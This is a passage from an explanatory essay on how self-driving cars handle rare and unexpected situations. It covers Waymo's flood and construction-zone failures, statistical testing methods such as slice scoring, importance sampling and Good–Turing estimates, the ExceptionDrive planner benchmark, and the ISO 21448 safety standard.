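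A passenger in Atlanta told AJC (2026), the city's newspaper, that her or his car got stuck three times on one trip. The car first pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park, and a remote agent had to back it out. Fifteen minutes later, it drove into a flooded street without slowing down and was stuck for five to ten minutes before getting out by itself. It then got stuck under a bridge. The trip involved failures that the recall does not describe. The car pulled over into floodwater, and its failure to slow down before the flooded street suggests that it had not detected the water at all. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which would not trigger a weather alert.

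By November the cars were making the opposite mistake. During a storm on the 18th, water spouted from manholes on Oak Street in San Francisco and flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the only passable lanes. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it suspended service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). Stopping was much better for the car and anyone in it than driving into the water, but it delayed the drivers behind, and a good human driver would have used the open lane.

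Floods are corner cases that occur in the cities where the companies operate. In April the car should have stopped. In Atlanta it needed to judge the water without waiting for an alert, and on Oak Street it needed a way around or a quick answer from a helper. Obstacle avoidance without recognition would have helped little in any of these places, because water lies flat and gives a lidar few reliable returns.

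### The outer loop

A fallback gets a car through one encounter, and the next car will meet the same thing with the same software. The National Academies therefore require what they call an *outer loop* for any system that works in an open world. Using a new type of vehicle as their example, they describe these steps:

1. Detect that the vehicle is new, and respond cautiously.
2. Work out what it is and how it behaves.
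3. Collect data on it, with separate sets for training and for verification.
4. Retrain the perception software to recognise it.
5. Change the control software, such as the part that plans the car's path, so that the car behaves properly around it.
6. Verify the whole system again before release.

The fifth step is easy to forget, but better recognition alone would not have kept the car out of April's flood, because the car detected the water. The National Academies want a separate team to collect the verification data for the sixth step. A team that gathers both sets is likely to overlook the same situations in each.

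The loop takes time, and every car has the defect until the loop is complete. Koopman, Kane and Black compare this to a "zero-day" attack, in which hackers exploit a flaw before anyone has a fix. If the trigger is a storm, many cars may fail within hours. A company therefore needs a restriction it can apply at once, as Waymo did with its maps and weather controls, and then a lasting repair. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noted that the final remedy for the flood defect was still under development and told Waymo to file an amended report once it had one.

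Waymo filed a recall because its cars had driven at speed through motorway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026), but the problem came back. In the autumn, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite the company's corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). No one was hurt, and Waymo limited its freeway driving in other states while it reviewed the cars' performance. Closures differ in their cones, signs, barriers and lane layouts, so a car that passes tests on the closures that prompted the recall can still drive into a different one.

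## Testing for rare inputs and for new ones

To test how a car handles construction closures in general, a team needs many different examples and a separate score for each type. Developers can build a test like this for any corner case because they can describe what belongs in it. For unexpected cases, they must rely on proxy inputs and statistics.

### Slices and severity

The simplest corner-case test scores each *slice* of the test data separately, such as pedestrians at night in rain. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, argue that the usual average leaves out information that engineers need, because it weights every image and every mistake equally, regardless of the surroundings. Detecting a stop sign on an empty road counts as much as detecting one at a crossing full of cyclists.

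A team that slices its data only by obvious categories, such as weather, time of day and type of road, may overlook other weaknesses. Koopman's (2018) slides for a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy*, show a perception system missing a person next to a light pole. Koopman's team also found that an early system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because nobody had trained it on rain or construction zones.

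Narrow slices contain few examples, so their scores are unreliable. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) tested software that recognises activities such as walking and falling from a wrist sensor, with five test recordings per activity. Even if the software classifies all five correctly, its true accuracy for that activity could be as low as 57 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

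If a detector misses none of n independent examples, the 95 percent upper limit on its true miss rate is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ 0.05. To show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 half-hidden pedestrians on rainy nights, a team therefore needs to test it on about 3,000 independent examples without a miss. Frames of the same pedestrian are not independent, so 3,000 frames of one man would not be enough. Bosch engineers Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that nearly identical frames from one video can also end up in both the training set and the test set, which makes the test score unreliable.

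Testers also have to decide how much each mistake matters. Safety engineers define risk as how often something happens multiplied by how bad it is. Abrecht and colleagues point out that classifying a person as road is more dangerous than classifying a bus as a truck, although a standard loss function treats the two alike. These invented figures show how severity can change which of two detectors looks better:

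| | Share of pedestrians | Missed by detector A | Missed by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly visible | 99.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Half hidden on a rainy night | 0.1% | 40% | 20% |
| Average | | 1.04% | 1.22% |
| Score with hidden pedestrians weighted 50 times | | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Half-hidden pedestrians get a weight of 50 because they tend to appear close to the car, which leaves it little time to detect them if it misses them at first. Detector B has the better weighted score, although detector A has the better average. The ranking changes at a weight of about 10, so a team should choose its weights before it sees the results.

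The National Academies want public datasets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would then have to keep the risk below a set limit across a range of scenario frequencies, not just those in the test data. For example, a detector that performs poorly on rainy nights could no longer pass just because such nights were rare in the city where the company recorded its images.

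### Combinations of conditions

A list of conditions, like the Zwicky box described earlier, can produce more combinations than anyone can test. Ten conditions with five possible values each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. A common compromise is *pairwise* testing, in which every pair of values from different conditions appears together in at least one test. This example has 1,125 pairs, and each test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough to cover them all.

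Pairwise tests will find a fault that needs only rain and darkness, but they may miss one that also needs a parked van, because they include that trio only by chance. Covering all 15,000 trios takes at least 125 tests, which is still feasible, but the number of tests needed grows quickly for larger combinations. According to the essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, once a team has dealt with the easy problems, the remaining failures come from interactions between half a dozen subsystems. A car with 100 subsystems has about 1.2 billion groups of six. Most of those groups presumably never cause trouble, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will.

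### Searching for failures in simulation

A tester can have a program search for combinations that make the car fail, instead of covering all combinations evenly. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) explains the usual terms. A *logical scenario* gives each parameter a distribution of values, such as how fast a pedestrian walks and how far ahead of the car she steps out. A *concrete scenario* fixes one value for each parameter. The program runs a concrete scenario in the simulator, measures how close the car came to hitting the pedestrian, and adjusts the values to shrink that gap, repeating these steps until the car fails.

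Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, contrast such generated cases with cases found in recorded data. They also argue that researchers have largely overlooked the knowledge of experts, who can identify possible failures before they appear in any data.

A search shows that the car can fail but not how often it would. Random sampling would answer that, but very slowly if failures are rare. Testers can speed it up by simulating dangerous conditions far more often than they occur and then correcting for it. If p(θ) is the real probability of scenario θ and q(θ) is its probability in the simulator, then over N runs

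failure rate ≈ (1/N) · Σ 1{the car fails in θᵢ} · p(θᵢ)/q(θᵢ)

Suppose pedestrians step out from behind vans in one real scenario in 10,000, and the tester puts them in half of 1,000 runs. The car fails in 100 of the runs with these pedestrians and in none of the others. Each failure is weighted by the scenario's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 50,000. With random sampling, the tester would need about five million runs to see 100 failures.

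The answer is only as accurate as p. If such pedestrians are really ten times as common as p implies, so are the failures. Recorded traffic can help in estimating p. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits one type of formula to driving behaviour, including its rare extremes, in datasets from several continents, and reports simulated crash rates consistent with real ones. Fitting to recordings makes the simulated drivers more realistic, but it gives no probability for things the recordings don't contain.

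A simulator also contains only what somebody put into it. In *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), Koopman describes a test car that had serious trouble with kangaroos in Australia because its distance estimates assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground. A billion simulated miles without kangaroos would not have revealed the fault. Repeating the same simulated tests after each repair has a similar limit, because a system that finally passes may still have bugs that those tests cannot find. Koopman, Kane and Black call this problem by its older name, the "pesticide paradox".

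### The same street with and without a hazard

*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for *planners*, the software that chooses a car's path. It adds hazards to real photographs to avoid the artificial look of a simulator. The researchers paired each of 850 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, with 21 types of hazard, such as a hidden pedestrian entering the car's path or a collapsed road surface. They used a vision-language model to remove combinations where the hazard would not make sense, which left 3,446 of the 17,850. They then used an image editor to insert each hazard without changing the rest of the scene. After a quality check, 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes remained. People inspected 168 of these pairs and rejected five, so about 95 of the full set are probably faulty.

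Each planner receives both versions of a scene, with all the non-visual inputs unchanged. The human driver's recorded path is no longer a correct answer for the edited version, since it may run straight through the hazard. Luo and colleagues therefore mark out a hazard region, the area that the car must not enter, and compute two main scores. The *unsafe rate* is the share of scenes in which the car's planned path enters that region. The *clearance score* averages the following quantity over all scenes, where d is the smallest distance between the planned path and the region, and d_safe is the distance required:

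0 if the path enters the region, otherwise min(d/d_safe, 1)

They also measure how far the planned path moves on average, presumably in metres, when the hazard appears.

| Planner | Unsafe rate | Clearance score | Average shift of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 1.57 |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 2.20 |
| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.68 |
| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% | 1.68 |
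| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% | 1.97 |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 1.40 |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 1.25 |

All seven planners did badly. The best was ST-P3, from 2022. When ST-P3 stayed out of the hazard region, it kept 96 percent of the required distance on average, while OmniDrive kept 57 percent. Impromptu VLA changed its path the most but was not the safest, so a larger change of path does not necessarily make a planner safer.

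The test scores a single planned path, whereas a real car would plan again a moment later, so an unsafe rate of 80 percent does not mean that these planners would crash into four out of five such hazards. Some hazards may also appear too close to a moving car for any planner to avoid. The main results do not report how often each planner's original path would have crossed the same region, which would be a helpful comparison. If that figure were 95 percent for ST-P3, the planner would have avoided a fair number of hazards because it saw them, but if the figure were 78 percent, seeing them would have made the planner no safer.

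The planners' reactions seem to have depended little on the type of hazard. Impromptu VLA's clearance score stayed between 17.9 and 20.3 percent across six families of hazard, from blocked lanes to damaged road surfaces. The score would probably have varied more if the planner recognised some hazards much better than others.

In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues asked a vision-language model to choose among five driving strategies. It picked an acceptable one 51.9 percent of the time. When another model first looked for hazards on the benchmark's list and reported what it found, this rose to 70.7 percent, and the share of choices that were not cautious enough fell from 45.5 to 29.2 percent. This is good evidence that a list of corner cases helps with the hazards on it, but it doesn't show what happens with hazards the list leaves out.

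Another benchmark, *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-Driving Corner Cases* (2025) by Chen, Li and colleagues, tests a model's understanding through language. According to Luo and colleagues, it pairs rare scenes with descriptions and driving suggestions. The two benchmarks complement each other because a model can describe a hole in the road correctly and still plan a path through it.

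### Objects held back from training

A test plan can't list unexpected cases, because any case the developers write down, such as "aircraft on the road", is one they have anticipated. Koopman makes the same criticism in his slides of test tracks and simulators, which test only what somebody has thought of.

Researchers therefore keep some kinds of object out of the training data to stand in for unexpected ones, then check how the system responds to them, usually with the AUROC and FPR95 scores described earlier. For example, a team could remove every image of a horse, train the detector, and then show it horses, which are new to the detector but familiar to the testers. To test the whole car, the team would also check whether it slows down and leaves room, because an alarm only protects people if it changes how the car drives.

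Held-out objects can stand in for new inputs only while they stay out of development. If the team adds horses to the training data after a poor result, the next test on horses measures a corner case. This also happens, more slowly, if the team never trains on horses but keeps choosing the detector that scores best on them. Abrecht and colleagues warn that repeated evaluation leaks information even from a test set that developers can't see. As a precaution, a separate group can hold several sets of objects and use each set only once.

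Even a new test set shows only how well the detector handles the objects the testers picked. RbA, the anomaly detector described earlier, had nearly perfect results on the road obstacles in one benchmark and very poor results on those in another. A team that tested RbA only on the first benchmark would have greatly overestimated its ability to detect obstacles.

### A billion test miles

Testing on real roads exposes vehicles to situations that testers don't have to think of themselves, but it is slow. Liu and Feng (2022) note that automated vehicles still face a seemingly endless range of rare, dangerous situations after millions of test miles. In his slides, Koopman estimates that if critical mishaps happen once in 100 million miles, a test should cover three to ten times that distance, or 300 million to a billion miles. A billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.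 At the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving in autumn 2025, it would take almost ten years.

Koopman then asks how much safer the car would be afterwards. Suppose the car meets one dangerous surprise per million miles, so the test produces about 1,000 surprises, and the team permanently fixes every kind of surprise it sees. With K equally common kinds, each turns up 1,000/K times on average. The chance that a given kind never turns up is e^(−1,000/K), which is the fraction of the original danger that remains.

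| Kinds of surprise | Average sightings of each kind | Share of kinds seen | Miles per surprise after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | Practically all | About 22 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 2.7 million |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.1 million |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 1.01 million |

The top and bottom rows are Koopman's examples of two cars that both start with one surprise per million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the team sees each kind about ten times in a billion miles of testing and can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the team sees about 1 percent of them, and fixing those barely improves the car. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), his introduction to a paper on the subject, Koopman warns that a heavy tail of surprises could defeat any simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

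Some real surprises are more common than others. The team finds and fixes the frequent ones first, so progress looks fast early on and then slows down.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

A company can estimate from its own records which of these worlds it is in. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose a fleet has recorded n surprises and f₁ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* is

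chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ f₁/n

To see why, we can remove each surprise from the record in turn and check whether it would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. It would have been new exactly when its kind occurs once in the record, so f₁ of the n surprises count as new. The fraction f₁/n estimates the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared, which *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the "missing mass".

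In the world with 100 kinds, very probably no kind would occur exactly once in the billion-mile test, so the estimate is about 0. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 would occur once and five would occur twice, so the estimate is 990/1,000 = 0.99. In the first world, the team should work on the corner cases it already knows. In the second, almost every future surprise will be of a new kind, so the car's safety depends mainly on its fallback.

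The company can tell these two cases apart in fewer than a billion miles. After 100 million miles and about 100 surprises, the estimate would be around 0.37 with 100 kinds and 0.999 with 100,000. Five surprises are too few, because even with only 100 kinds they are all different about 90 percent of the time, which gives an estimate of 1. That estimate is reasonable, since the sixth surprise will very probably be a new kind. But it describes only the next surprise, not the total number of kinds, so a company has to watch how the estimate changes as the miles add up.

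The method assumes that surprises are independent. Events that affect a whole fleet at once, such as the storms and power cuts described earlier, break this assumption. If one storm sends 500 cars into floods, the record gains 500 sightings of the same kind, and f₁/n falls although the cars are no better prepared for anything else. *Forking* (2026), a paper on training language models, tested the estimate on ordinary text, where words are not independent either. It used the estimate to predict how often a familiar phrase would continue in a way that never appeared in the training data. The predictions were consistently low, at 86 to 94 percent of the true figure.

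The world and the car must also stay the same for earlier records to remain reliable. A software update can introduce failures that don't appear in those records, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with school buses.

The hardest requirement is agreeing on how to count kinds. If the fleet's analysts file every surprise under "object on road" or "odd behaviour", no kind occurs only once and the estimate is 0. If they use labels as specific as "grey twin-engined aircraft at dusk", almost every kind occurs once and the estimate is close to 1. They should choose the categories before looking at the data, and two surprises should share a category only if the same fix would deal with both.

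Pal and colleagues show that measured coverage depends on how the kinds are defined. They count a kind as poorly covered if the dataset has fewer than some minimum number of examples of it, not only if it has none. They sorted one public set of activity recordings first by activity alone, which gave 14 kinds, and then by activity, sensor tilt and intensity of movement, which gave 78. The second sorting put a larger share of the same data in poorly covered kinds.

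When they described their own wrist-sensor data in still finer detail, about 95 percent of the recordings belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. They found the same percentage for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code and conclude that poor coverage is a general property of machine learning in use. The match is weak evidence for that, since a coarser or finer description would have produced a different percentage. Their calculations also treat each kind's share of the data as its true probability, which gives a kind that never appeared a probability of zero. The 95 percent therefore leaves out the unseen kinds, whose probability Good–Turing estimates.

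Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each kind of surprise by the harm it could do. This works for rare kinds, but nobody can assign a severity to a kind that has never happened. One terrible event could still occur even when the Good–Turing estimate is low.

### What the standards require

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known by its number, ISO 21448, deals with cars that are dangerous although nothing in them is broken, for example because a detector fails to recognise something. It divides scenarios into four areas, which correspond roughly to the two kinds of input:

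| Area | Scenario | Example | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A half-hidden man on a rainy night, once the car handles him reliably | Corner case |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | The same man while the detector still misses him | Corner case |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | An aircraft that nobody thought of and the car doesn't brake for | Unexpected case, or a corner case the team overlooked |
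| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | An aircraft that nobody thought of but the car brakes for anyway | Unexpected case, or a corner case the team overlooked |

The match is imperfect because the standard classifies scenarios by what the team knows, not by what it could have known. A road worker with a stop sign belongs in Area 3 if the team forgot about road workers, even though any driving instructor could have described the scene.

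Under clause 7 of the standard, developers must identify *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that bring out a weakness. Clause 10 covers tests of known scenarios. Clause 11 requires evidence that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13 requires the company to keep monitoring its cars in use. The Good–Turing estimate could supply part of the evidence for clause 11, since multiplying it by the number of dangerous surprises per mile gives the rate of new ones.

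The 2019 edition of ISO's standard was meant mainly for driver assistance, while the 2022 edition extends to fully automated driving. Koopman, in *Coverage Driven Metrics*, doubts that the standard's approach of finding and fixing cases carries over so easily to cars without drivers. A system that corrects nine out of ten of a driver's mistakes is useful if it does no harm the tenth time, but a car without a driver has to handle the tenth case too. For highly automated cars, the standard suggests turning a risk limit for the whole vehicle into requirements that engineers can check for each component, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes it for being vague about how to do this. A team may know how many serious crashes per billion miles are acceptable and still not know how many pedestrians its detector may miss.

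Newer documents go into more detail. ISO 34502 (2022), a separate standard on testing scenarios, has annexes on varying parameters, dividing up the space of possible tests, and using random tests within set limits to find unknown critical scenarios. These tests vary things somebody has listed, so they are better at finding overlooked corner cases than unexpected inputs such as aircraft. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, ISO 21448 and the newer ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, both require developers to specify "spatial edge case scenarios". The paper's example of a triggering condition under ISO 21448 is a particular layout of the surroundings that exposes a gap in what the system can do.

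Abrecht and colleagues, whose earlier work influenced ISO/PAS 8800, list 14 reasons why a neural network in a car may have hidden weaknesses:

| Source | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| The open world | Nobody can specify the ODD completely; data cover it insufficiently; the world changes over time |
| The data | Test information leaks into development; labels are poor; data are biased; data come from a different domain |
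| The network | Design choices have side effects; uncertainty estimates are unreliable; small changes in the input alter the output; people can't follow how it reaches an answer |
| The evaluation | Intention, specification and behaviour differ; scores ignore safety; predictions for rare cases are unknown |

The list helps a team check whether it has forgotten a source of failure. It deliberately leaves out remedies and does not set pass criteria. Electric scooters illustrate the concern about change over time. When people began riding them, many datasets contained none, and Abrecht and colleagues say that a detector would generally classify the riders as pedestrians. As a result, a car that had passed every test the year before could badly misjudge a rider's speed.

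### Whether anyone can list the tail

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye claim that the right tools can list the rare cases in the long tail. Koopman considers the tail endless for practical purposes. He includes strange objects, local customs such as putting a chair in the street to reserve a parking space, and students who run across a busy road from the bus just before classes start. In his view, companies must catch enough of these cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, which he thinks is easily a decade away, if they can do it at all.

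Much of the disagreement comes from how broadly each side defines a case. A few thousand broad cases, such as "debris on the road", might cover almost everything a car will meet. But a broad case is useful only if training on some examples of it makes the car safe with the rest, and debris can be a plastic bag or an engine block. If a team has to split "debris" into hundreds of narrower cases before the training works, the list may be as long as Koopman fears.

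Neither side has published the figures that would settle this. Mobileye presents a gallery of odd scenes that its agent, Meteor, found and named, but the gallery doesn't show what share of future surprises will fall into the named categories. Koopman assumed 100,000 kinds of surprise for the sake of the arithmetic, and his slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The power law in driving behaviour described earlier gives his argument little support, because it describes how extreme ordinary driving gets, not how many kinds of surprise exist.

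The robotaxi failures that made the news offer some evidence for each side. Stopped school buses, floods and motorway closures are easy to name, and they kept causing failures, as one would expect if a moderate number of cases caused most of the trouble. But identifying these cases was not enough to fix them. News reports are also a poor sample, because reporters notice a second flooded robotaxi more readily than a strange event that fits no pattern.

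Mobileye could test its claim by freezing its list of named scenarios, letting its cars drive for another year, and counting how many new surprises fit a scenario on the list. It would also have to report how often the trained system failed on the surprises that fit, because very broad names would cover most surprises whether or not the system could handle them. If few surprises fell outside the list and the system handled the rest, Mobileye would be right about its own roads and cars. Until a company publishes such counts, it is safer to plan for Koopman's view, because building a better fallback than needed is less dangerous than meeting new hazards without one.
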